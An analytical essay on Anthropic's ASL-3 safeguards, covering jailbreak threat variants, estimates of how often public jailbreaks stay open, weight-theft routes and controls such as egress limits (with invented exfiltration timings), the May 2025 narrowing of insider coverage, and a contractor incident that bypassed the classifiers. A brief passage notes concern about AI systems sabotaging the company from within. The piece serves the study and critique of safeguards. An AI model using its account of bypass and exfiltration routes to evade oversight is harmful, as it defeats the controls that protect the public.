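The monitoring criterion has two parts, and Anthropic does much better on one than on the other. It has a clear process for reviewing the safeguards. Anthropic says it will watch for:

- changes in the threat model, such as how long an attacker would need access to the model
- changes in the safeguards that protect each deployed model
- differences in how well the safeguards work across its products
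- public universal jailbreaks
- leaked credentials, especially from customers with exemptions
- gaps in what the classifiers cover
- signs that a jailbreak is worth more elsewhere than the bug bounty pays

If Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer must also consider all these factors before the company releases a novel model or a significantly new form of access, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic will reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

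The criterion also requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, but the report specifies very little. Anthropic writes that it may strengthen its defences if it sees "excessive public exploits" or if jailbreaks take "minimal effort", but it doesn't define either phrase. It gives larger classifiers and higher bounties as examples of possible responses, without committing to any. A rule that met the criterion might require Anthropic to switch to a stricter classifier if public jailbreaks worked on more than three days in any 30, and to keep using it until the problem was fixed. Such a rule would prevent Anthropic from deciding after the fact that a bad month had been acceptable.

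### Seven ways around the safeguards

Anthropic considers seven "threat variants", each a different way for an attacker to get substantial help from the model. They fall into five groups.

**Public jailbreaks.** Anthropic considers this the most important variant, and in its report it gives several reasons to expect such jailbreaks to be rare. It says they are difficult to find and that it can repair them. It also argues that few people have much reason to look for them, because the classifiers block only a narrow range of topics and legitimate users who run into them can apply for an exemption. This is a plausible advantage of narrow filters, since a filter that obstructed millions of people would give many more of them a reason to break it. Anthropic also expects the system to become more robust over time, because Sharma and colleagues found that training against one kind of jailbreak can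 protect against unfamiliar kinds.

**Private jailbreaks.** An attacker could find a jailbreak alone or buy one, perhaps on a black market. Anthropic argues that the attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online, because Anthropic can start fixing the vulnerability once it learns of it. Selling a jailbreak would also be difficult, because any buyer might report it and claim the bounty. The seller would need a few discreet customers who happened to include the attacker, and the attacker would also risk detection when buying.

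This answer is weaker if many different jailbreaks exist, because bounty hunters could report a dozen while the attacker's continues to work. Anthropic's partial reply, in its February 2026 Risk Report, is that many of the known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing them may also block some that nobody has reported. But in May 2025 Anthropic thought it "unlikely" that an attacker would find a private jailbreak alone, and by February it called this "plausible".

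The August 2026 report gives another reason for doubt. As Mowshowitz reads it, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Few attackers could match a government institute, but its success suggests that bounty hunters miss jailbreaks that more capable teams can find.

An attacker might abuse an exemption by getting approval as a trusted customer or by stealing a trusted customer's API key. Anthropic relies on vetting these customers, setting security requirements for them and monitoring their use. It judged this kind of abuse unlikely in both reports, but in February it added "though not implausible".

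Two variants involve theft of the model's weights, either by the attacker or by someone else who makes an unguarded copy widely available. Anthropic considers both unlikely because of its security controls, and adds that a thief would have to distribute the copy without the company noticing and shutting it down. That second barrier is weak, since a company cannot recall files that many people have already downloaded.

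An attacker might ask only about topics that seem harmless and piece the answers together. Anthropic says its classifiers are designed to block this, but it reports no test of how well they do, and Cunningham and colleagues later found gaps of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the design limits how effective such tactics are.

An argument of this kind also depends on the list being complete, and this list left out the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The classifiers did not run on those platforms for eleven months, so the contractors did not need a jailbreak or a stolen model. Anthropic had not knowingly exempted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors during that time. The Next Web also describes a separate incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get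 an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic concluded from the lapse on the rating platforms that other undiscovered faults of this kind were more likely.

### The estimate of one day in five to ten

Anthropic makes one numerical prediction about how often its main defence will fail. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It does not explain how it arrived at this figure.

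Over a project of 30 days, the estimate allows for three to six days on which a public jailbreak works. If each day were independent of the others, the chance of at least one such day would be

*P(at least one open day) = 1 − (1 − p)^30*

where *p* is the chance that a jailbreak is available on any given day. At one day in ten, the result is about 96%. At one day in five, it is over 99%. If a single day of access were enough, an attacker who checked regularly would almost certainly get it within a month.

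Anthropic's case therefore depends on attackers needing help repeatedly. Suppose someone needs 12 rounds of advice, each round depends on the results of the last, and they can complete one round on each open day. They would need an average of 120 days if one day in ten were open, or 60 days if one in five were, compared with 12 days with unrestricted access. This serious delay would give Anthropic more time to close the remaining gaps, but it would not necessarily stop someone willing to spend months on the project.

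#### What happens when the open days come together

Open days are unlikely to be independent, because a public jailbreak normally keeps working until Anthropic fixes it. The next table shows how much this matters. It divides time into blocks, each open or closed independently of the others, and assumes that a 30-day project starts at the beginning of a block. The total share of open days is the same in every row.

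| How openings occur | Chance of any opening, at 1 day in 10 | Chance of any opening, at 1 day in 5 | Average open days for those who get any, at 1 day in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single days | 96% | Over 99% | 3.1 |
| Blocks of 5 days | 47% | 74% | 6.4 |
| Blocks of 10 days | 27% | 49% | 11.1 |
| One block of 30 days | 10% | 20% | 30 |

When openings cluster, fewer attackers find one during their project, but those who do get help for longer without interruption. Scattered single days are most useful to an attacker who needs just one good answer. But Anthropic worries about the attacker who needs sustained help, and a long opening makes that attacker much more dangerous than the same number of scattered days would. Such a person could also delay the project until a jailbreak appeared. If each opening lasted ten days and one day in ten was open overall, the average wait would be about three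 months.

#### Anthropic's replies

In response to the worry that one day in five to ten is a lot, Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks will probably make the model's answers worse, and that it can usually patch them quickly. It also says that if jailbreaks appear far more often than it expects, it will very likely notice and consider more burdensome defences.

The reply about worse answers partly repeats an assumption, because the estimate already covers only "highly effective" jailbreaks, which by definition don't make the answers too much worse. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak meets this condition. In a post proposing a way to rate jailbreaks, Anthropic also says there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. So even with a complete record of jailbreaks, people could disagree about which days to count.

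The reply about speed is more important, because the share of open days depends directly on how long repairs take:

*share of days open ≈ average days from publication to repair ÷ average days between new public jailbreaks*

If Anthropic takes ten days to find and fix each public jailbreak, it can stay within the estimate only if new ones appear at least 50 to 100 days apart. If it takes 30 days, they must be at least 150 to 300 days apart. Anthropic's target of 1 to 10 days doesn't cover fundamental weaknesses, and a single one that took months to fix could use up all the time that jailbreaks can stay open in a year under the estimate.

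The estimate also does not count private jailbreaks, which may keep working for longer because Anthropic has to discover them first. It describes the easiest path for an unskilled attacker and does not cover skilled attackers.

### Two assumptions about the attacker

Anthropic states that its analysis assumes attackers need persistent help and want the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Based on its talks with experts, it calls both assumptions uncertain but "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk".

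The main doubt about persistent help is whether a novice needs it, since one session might produce a good enough plan. Anthropic expects that a person with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice. If this is wrong, the classifiers would still help, since they block short requests as well as long ones, but Anthropic acknowledges that it would be less sure of their protection.

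Mowshowitz raised this objection when Anthropic repeated the assumption in its August 2026 report. He agreed that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but argued that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few bottlenecks, in which case a single exchange could make a large difference. Anthropic had already argued that a single exchange is unlikely to help much because its models have poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz answered that the attacker might lack a specific piece of knowledge rather than a strategy. His point is consistent with Anthropic's threat model, in which making these weapons often includes bottleneck steps.

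The weapons-acquisition trial provides some evidence for each side. Up to two days with an unguarded Opus 4 improved people's plans considerably, but every plan still contained a critical failure, so anyone who tried to carry one out would probably have needed further help. The trial doesn't show whether one more session would have corrected the mistakes.

The assumption about the type of weapon matters because Anthropic claims to meet the standard for CBRN capabilities in general, but the launch classifiers covered only biological weapons. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on Claude's training to refuse. Anthropic can defend this choice under its own reading of the standard because it considers biology the most likely source of catastrophe. The safeguards did not meet the standard under any reading that requires significant obstacles for each type of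 CBRN weapon.

### How the argument compares with a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's policy similarly requires an affirmative case that the safeguards are adequate.

The deployment safeguards report has many of the features of a good safety case. It states its main claim and its assumptions, connects them to evidence, lists the limits of that evidence, and says which changes would prompt a review. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can usually identify exactly which premise they dispute.

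What it lacks is a step that connects the test results to the risk. A full safety case against misuse would estimate something like this:

*added risk = number of attackers × share who get past the safeguards × extra chance of success the model gives them × harm if they succeed*

Anthropic can learn something from red-teaming about the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and from uplift trials about how much the model's help raises their chance of success. The public report never combines the two, so readers can't tell from it how much safer the world is when a jailbreak takes 50 hours instead of one. The change removes nearly all the risk if most attackers would give up after an afternoon, but much less if the few who matter are patient and skilled.

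Anthropic doesn't know the number of attackers or their chances of success, but it could still estimate both using wide ranges, as it later did for novel weapons, and check whether its conclusion held at the pessimistic end. It could then set a limit on acceptable risk and use monitoring data to check whether the risk stayed below it. This would also meet much of the monitoring criterion.

### Anthropic's own assessment in 2026

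When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it counted the ASL-3 deployment standard among the old policy's successes. It said that having to comply had driven it to develop increasingly accurate input and output classifiers, and that other companies had since adopted similar ones for biological weapons. It also said that the standard had proved feasible to meet alone and at a reasonable cost. This supports the view that the policy changed the company's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were sufficient.

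The first Risk Report, published the same month, contains more direct evidence. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its classifiers since May 2025. Its threat intelligence contractors had found none in private forums, though the company acknowledges that they may have failed to gain access to the right ones. Bug bounty participants and outside red-teamers had found some universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had patched all but the most recent.

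On the available evidence, the estimate of one day in five to ten was too pessimistic about public jailbreaks, since Anthropic knew of no days when one was available. This is the best support for Anthropic's case because it comes from more than six months of real use rather than a contest. But Anthropic may have missed some jailbreaks, and by then it had given less priority to the offline monitoring that was supposed to reveal those in use.

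Anthropic was slow to fix privately reported jailbreaks, which weakens the claim about speed, though it does not say how long the fixes took. The delays did not affect the estimate because none of these jailbreaks had become public. If someone had posted one online, the delay in fixing it would have counted, so the number of open days may be low partly because the people who found the jailbreaks kept them private.

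Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It also judged that it met the standard it now recommends to the whole industry, under which developers must present a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using their products or stealing their models. This is more demanding than showing that significant obstacles exist, because it concerns the final level of risk.

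The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", after discovering that it had overlooked the contractor platforms in its first Risk Report. The classifiers had been off on those platforms for the whole period the report covered. Contests and bug bounties could not have revealed the problem, because they test how well the classifiers resist attack, not whether they are running everywhere they should be.

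## How were the model weights protected, and was the requirement lowered first?

Anthropic lowered its security requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the new version. The company no longer required protection against theft by insiders who have access to the systems that process model weights. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its controls would have met the earlier requirement. Anthropic has described many of the controls but has published no test results for them.

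### What a thief could do with the weights

Someone who steals the model weights can run them on other machines without Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic cannot monitor those conversations, stop them by closing an account, or apply fixes to the stolen copy.

The model's refusal training is stored in the weights, but someone who steals them can remove it with further training. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic accepts that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove, and adds that its red-teaming tests might be impossible to pass if the weights were released. In the activation report, Anthropic says theft could give an attacker "persistent and unfettered access". Its threat model is based on the assumption that a weapon-maker needs such access.

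Theft also does more lasting damage than a jailbreak, which stops working once Anthropic blocks it. A novice is unlikely to steal the weights of a large model or to own the hardware to run them. The greater danger is that a skilled thief passes the weights on or sells access to a copy without safeguards.

Under Anthropic's policy, capability testers must assume that the model weights could be stolen, which is one reason they test versions of the model without safety training. Anthropic also leaves some margin in its assessments in case someone steals a model and improves it in the months after testing.

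### Which attackers the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard names the groups that Anthropic must be "highly protected" against, and those it need not be. This was the position after the change of 14 May:

| Attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
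| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for or under pressure from a state | No |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No |

The last row covers groups that can develop new attacks using flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic excludes these groups and the targeted state programmes because it expects testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense if the thief wants to use the model to build a weapon, since a state with its own experts gains little from help aimed at novices. But it does not address a state or hacking group that steals the weights for commercial or intelligence reasons and then loses control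 of them.

Anthropic is not consistent about which attackers the standard covers. The policy's executive summary describes it as protection against "non-state attackers", without mentioning the exceptions. The activation report excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", meaning skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. That could be a larger group than the roughly ten that the policy excludes.

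### Six ways to steal a model

Anthropic considered six routes an attacker might take. The first four are ways of getting in, the fifth is a way of reaching the weights once inside, and the sixth is a way of getting them out.

| Route | Examples | A control that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, a stolen laptop | Lists of approved software |
| Supply chain | A tampered software library or development tool | Reviewed and signed code changes |
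| Physical attack | Breaking into an office, planting a bug, coercing an employee | Office security and guest rules |
| Cloud systems | An exposed server, a badly configured cloud resource | Divided networks, review of infrastructure changes |
| Privilege escalation | Someone with limited access expands it until they reach the weights | Two-party approval |
| Exfiltration | Sending the weights out over the network | Limits on outgoing data |

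Anthropic itself matches controls to attack routes only for devices, the supply chain and exfiltration. The other pairings are inferences from what each control does. Anthropic developed this threat model internally, asked outside partners to check that it was complete, and ran simulated attacks to look for controls it had overlooked.

Two of the routes involve Anthropic employees. An attacker might coerce one into helping, or one with limited access might find a way to get more. Anthropic therefore still plans for insider threats, even though the standard no longer requires it to stop insiders who already have access to the relevant systems.

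### The main controls

Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and describes four of them in some detail. It considers only one, the limit on outgoing data, unusual. The other three follow practices that security-conscious companies already use.

**Two-party control** governs access to the weights. An employee who needs access must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still lacks the physical key and the second person's approval. The control is weaker against two people working together, or against someone who gets approval for a legitimate task and then misuses the access.

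Anthropic protects employees' computers with **approved-software lists** (binary allowlisting), which let a program run only if it is on the list. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new ones. Anthropic combines the lists with software that monitors each device for suspicious behaviour. It claims that together they block "less sophisticated malware", a modest claim for a standard meant to stop organised cybercrime.

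**Code review and signing** make it harder to slip a malicious change into the software that handles the weights. For the most sensitive code, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, assigns critical parts to named teams and makes programmers sign their changes cryptographically, which shows who made each one. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which keeps development fast. Anthropic gives no figure for how often Claude misses a harmful change.

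The other controls Anthropic mentions are mostly standard. They include encryption, access based on an employee's role, a restricted list of hardware suppliers, central security logs and honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to use fake model weights as honeypots, sweep its offices regularly for intruders and search for surveillance equipment.

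### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

The fourth control, egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can flow out of the secure systems that hold the weights. It relies on the weights being a very large file, which is harder to move out of a network unnoticed than something as small as a password.

The basic calculation is simple:

*time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave*

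Anthropic has published neither the size of the weights nor the transfer rate, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Stealing them would take about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second.

The limit helps only if the theft takes longer than Anthropic needs to notice and stop it. If its security team needed a day, the slower rate would leave more than ten days to spare, but at the faster rate the theft would be complete long before the team could stop it. Stopping the theft partway can still be enough, because a copy with large parts missing is of little use.

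A thief could get the weights out in less time by compressing them, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, or by sending them through several connections at once, if the limit applies to each connection separately.

| Invented case | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, one connection | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| Compressed to a quarter of the size | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
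| Compressed, and sent through four connections | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

In the last case, a security team would have less than a day even at the slower rate. The total flow therefore matters more than the limit on any one connection. Anthropic also has to let some data out, including Claude's answers to customers and its researchers' results. A patient thief could try to hide the weights in this ordinary traffic, so the limit works best where Anthropic knows what normal traffic looks like.

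Anthropic says that building the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, and that this has already helped it detect and respond to threats. But it calls the limits "preliminary". It expects that "over time" they will become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone notices, even for an attacker who has otherwise badly compromised its systems. This implies that the limits, Anthropic's most distinctive control, were not yet that low when Opus 4 came out.

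Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep the weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, and sees the limits as a step towards that. An airgap would make researchers' work much less convenient. When a reader asked why an AI company would resist stronger security, one participant in the discussion gave this as an example, along with having a second person inspect all the code and commands a researcher runs on the weights.

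### Staff, audits and certificates

Anthropic estimates in its policy that ASL-3 security will require "roughly 5-10%" of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In May 2025, it reported that 5.2% did and said this fulfilled the commitment, which it narrowly does.

A year earlier, in May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. That forecast was wrong, and the share fell by about a third, to 5.2%. The security team could still have grown. If the company's total workforce grew by more than about 54% over the year, 5.2% of the new total would be more people than 8% of the old one. Anthropic may also have counted differently each time.

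The certificates are easier to check but tell us less about theft. Anthropic lists four:

- **SOC 2 Type 2**, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time
- **ISO 27001**, an international standard for managing information security
- **ISO 42001**, a similar standard for managing AI systems
- **CSA STAR Level 2**, a cloud security certification that involves an outside assessment

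All four required audits, so outsiders have examined how Anthropic runs its security. But many companies hold certificates like these, which don't test whether an organised criminal group could steal a model. The policy also points to more specific guidance, including a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights. Anthropic's description of its own measures mentions general frameworks for cybersecurity and software development, but not the RAND report.

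The policy calls for plans to audit the security programme. Anthropic expected these to include independent checks of its threat model, an audit of whether a sample of the controls works in practice, and regular tests by leading red-teamers. By May 2025, outside auditors had examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they made "important suggestions" for improving it. A design audit can establish that a control would work if built and used as intended, but not whether staff use it that way. Anthropic reports no audit of how the finished ASL-3 controls operate, though it promises further outside reviews of their effectiveness.

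Anthropic also employs penetration testers, who try to break into its systems with its permission. It does not say how many attempts they made, how far they got or what they found.

Anthropic's list of future work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which suggests that the controls had gaps at launch. Any large company makes some exceptions, for instance when an old system cannot support a new rule, but one exception in the wrong place can undo a control. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

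### The change of 14 May 2025

Anthropic made the change in a footnote about insiders. The table compares the new footnote with the one in version 2.0, from October 2024.

| | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promises to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom it leaves out | Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
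| What makes an insider sophisticated | No definition | Having persistent access to systems that process model weights, or being able to request temporary access |

"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill as it normally would, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts as a sophisticated insider and an expert hacker in the finance department as a basic one. The main text of the standard still lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, so a reader who skips the footnote would not know that Anthropic excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

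The excluded employees are still supervised. Two-party control applies to anyone who needs access to the weights, and most of them are people the standard no longer covers. But Anthropic no longer has to show that this control, or any other, is good enough to stop them.

This was at least the second time Anthropic had narrowed the standard. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, it promised that ASL-3 would provide "some defense against state-level attackers". Version 2.0 still covered untargeted state attacks but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic presented that change as a clarification.

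#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic calls the May 2025 change a "minor revision" on its public page of updates. The changelog at the end of the policy gives different reasons for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security.

For CBRN-3, Anthropic says the danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It adds that only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model, and that they therefore do not significantly affect the risk.

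The first point is plausible, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak in seconds. The second is weaker because, although having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, a single successful one could put the model on the internet, where large numbers of people could use it without safeguards.

For AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic says the danger generally doesn't depend on theft. It is more worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within. If so, it is odd that the policy's main required safeguard at this threshold is a standard for preventing theft. Anthropic's argument would justify requiring a different safeguard at least as well as it justifies weakening the theft standard.

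### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change the day after the launch. He welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute", and he disputed that the change was minor.

Greenblatt's first concern was the size of the excluded group. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights or how many people could get access to one. He guessed that the group might include every employee who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of an AI company's technical staff.

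If the group is large, the change also affects protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and using that employee's access. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without also being protected against its own staff. Two-party control partly addresses this concern, because one stolen account shouldn't be enough to reach the weights. How fully it does so depends on whether the control covers every system that processes the weights or only direct requests for access to them. Anthropic's description mentions only direct requests.

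Greenblatt also pointed out that the old requirement gave employees an easy way to judge the company's security. If an engineer could steal the weights, the company was probably falling short, and the engineer could say so. Under the new footnote, the company might still meet the standard even if an engineer with access could steal them.

Greenblatt was more worried about models that can speed up AI research than about biological weapons. He had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at the CBRN-3 threshold, though he thought people might steal increasingly valuable models for other reasons and the models could then spread widely. ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, which for AI research is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. He thought Anthropic might not require better security until AI was making research about five times faster, and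 that a less careful developer or a hostile state would have good reason to steal such a model well before then.

#### Was Anthropic already breaking its policy?

Greenblatt's most serious suggestion was that Anthropic may have been out of compliance before it changed the footnote, since the security standard applied as soon as the company decided it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed that standard. He asked why Anthropic changed the rule a few days before the launch if its security measures were good enough under the old one.

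A shortfall in security could have delayed Anthropic's next models as well as Opus 4. If Anthropic can neither meet the security standard nor find an equally strong interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, the policy requires it to delete the weights. Anthropic must also pause the training of any model that proves comparable or more capable until the security standard is in place. The deployment standard has no such condition on training.

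Greenblatt allowed for several explanations under which Anthropic complied throughout:

- It had temporary measures that met the old requirement but cost too much to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A late security assessment found a weakness, and Anthropic used temporary measures until it had changed the policy.
- It decided that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 only after 14 May, so the old requirement never applied to the model.

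He hoped the third was wrong, because it would mean Anthropic made the decision in the eight days before release. He also said it would be especially bad if the company had put off its tests until the requirement was lower.

The public record is not enough to settle the question. Anthropic has not given the date on which it formally decided that it could not rule out CBRN-3. The auditors' suggestions about the initial design are equally consistent with a late discovery of a weakness and with a routine review many months earlier. The timing is good reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation. In the changelog, Anthropic explains why it thought the new scope was right, but not why it made the change that week.

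Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He roughly guessed that current models with no safeguards at all would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which he did not consider an existential risk. He said a temporary lapse in Opus 4's security did not seem "like that big of a deal". He also thought most other AI companies had worse policies. In his view, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, but had much weaker ones. He mainly worried that outsiders would still be unable to check compliance when the stakes were higher.

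### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

The footnote also mattered outside Anthropic. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, having sent Anthropic a similar argument one or two months earlier. His argument starts from the fact that Anthropic runs Claude in other companies' data centres, so Claude's weights are at most as secure as those companies make them.

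The argument has four steps:

1. The policy requires protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of the weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of the companies ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
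4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.

For the last step, Habryka cites a paper by Anthropic on protecting a model on someone else's hardware. Most of its recommendations are not standard practice in data centres, and he infers that the data centres Anthropic uses probably don't follow them all. He also thinks the cloud companies don't fall under the exception for about ten very capable non-state groups, because they have no state backing and would not need a novel attack to steal the weights from machines they own.

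Habryka complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do. He did not call the arrangement reckless. In a postscript, he suggested with less confidence that the newly announced plan to host Claude in Microsoft's data centres made the problem worse, because he understood their security to be weaker than Google's or Amazon's.

#### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. His account agrees with the activation report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, such as code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insider threats.

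Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even if their executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the 14 May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. This defence was that the policy doesn't require protection against the attack Habryka described, whereas Clinton's public reply was that the protections apply everywhere.

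Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who co-wrote its October 2025 report on sabotage risk (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) and whom Habryka calls only "Holden" in the thread, also said the scenario was out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that he thought supported this.

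Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and that none of them read the word this way. He thought Karnofsky's definition would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that he expected insiders at Anthropic to outnumber those outside it.

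The two men were counting different groups of people. The policy refers to access to *systems that process* model weights, which could include anyone who can log in to the right machine. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Greenblatt had objected to the policy's phrase in May. Six months later Karnofsky, a senior person at Anthropic, said that even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way.

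Under Karnofsky's narrower reading, only people with authorised access count as sophisticated insiders. Most data centre staff and executives don't have that access, so a theft by them would again count as the work of a corporate espionage team, which the policy covers. Habryka thought this put Anthropic in violation of the policy again.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. The footnote that defines the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", which would be a strange way to refer to executives at Google. The policy also has a separate criterion for partners' environments, under which Anthropic must document how models there will meet the same requirements. The best support for Karnofsky's reading is that security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including contractors and partners. One commenter searched the RAND report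 for comparison and found that it nearly always mentions only employees, though its wording seems to leave room for others.

#### Could a cloud company really steal the weights?

Another participant in the discussion disputed Habryka's technical claim. Amazon designed Nitro, the system that runs its cloud servers, so that no employee, however senior, can access a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. The participant argued that Habryka had confused physical access to a machine with access to the data on it.

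Habryka answered that researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into hardware when they have unrestricted physical access to it, and that current data centre equipment isn't designed to withstand this. Both points can be true, because a design like Nitro protects well against a single dishonest employee, while Habryka's scenario involves a company that turns its own resources against a customer. He probably overstated how easy the theft would be on the best-protected systems, and neither side had evidence about the machines that hold Claude's weights.

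The motive is also doubtful. Critics pointed out that the theft would be a felony, and that the consequences of getting caught would far outweigh any gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Although that makes an attack unlikely by his own estimate, Anthropic's policy promises protection against whole classes of attacker, including those that probably won't try.

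Karnofsky said that at this level of capability he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and that the threat called for "security that screens off most opportunistic attackers". ASL-2 already required almost exactly that level of security. If he was right, the ASL-3 Security Standard required more than the biological threat did, and Anthropic could have openly defended a weaker standard. Instead it kept the ambitious wording of the main text and narrowed its meaning in a footnote.

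Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He also said the exchange had made him more doubtful about putting so much detail in the policy, because it's hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk the most.

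### How the policy affected security overall

Anthropic replaced the policy three months later. In his commentary on the new version, Mowshowitz quotes Habryka, who called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that the company should never have published it.

Karnofsky assessed the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he published in a personal capacity on the day of the change, 24 February 2026. He wrote that one of the policy's original aims was to act as a forcing function, meaning a commitment that pushes a company to improve its safeguards sooner than it otherwise would. He called resistance to jailbreaks, the subject of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, "a partial success story" and the effect on information security "a mixed success/failure story". He was more critical of the preparations for ASL-4 and ASL-5, where he thought the policy had created "the wrong incentives".

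The events of May 2025 give some support to both halves of his verdict on security. Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet a standard it had set for itself, but it also rewrote that standard in the week before the launch. One of the controls made it trace how data leaves its systems.

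## What was withheld, and how much could outsiders verify?

Outsiders could verify only a small part of Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards. They could test the classifiers, within limits, but had to trust the company on the threat model, the security controls and the judgement that the safeguards were enough. Anthropic published more about deployment than its policy required, and it had good reasons to keep some details secret. Its reasons for leaving out simple counts and rates were weaker. Neither of its two reports on the safeguards names an independent reviewer who read the full argument.

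### Anthropic's reasons for removing material

At the front of the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic says that its internal version has more detail on sensitive subjects, such as proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. These are examples, so the public version may leave out detail on other subjects too.

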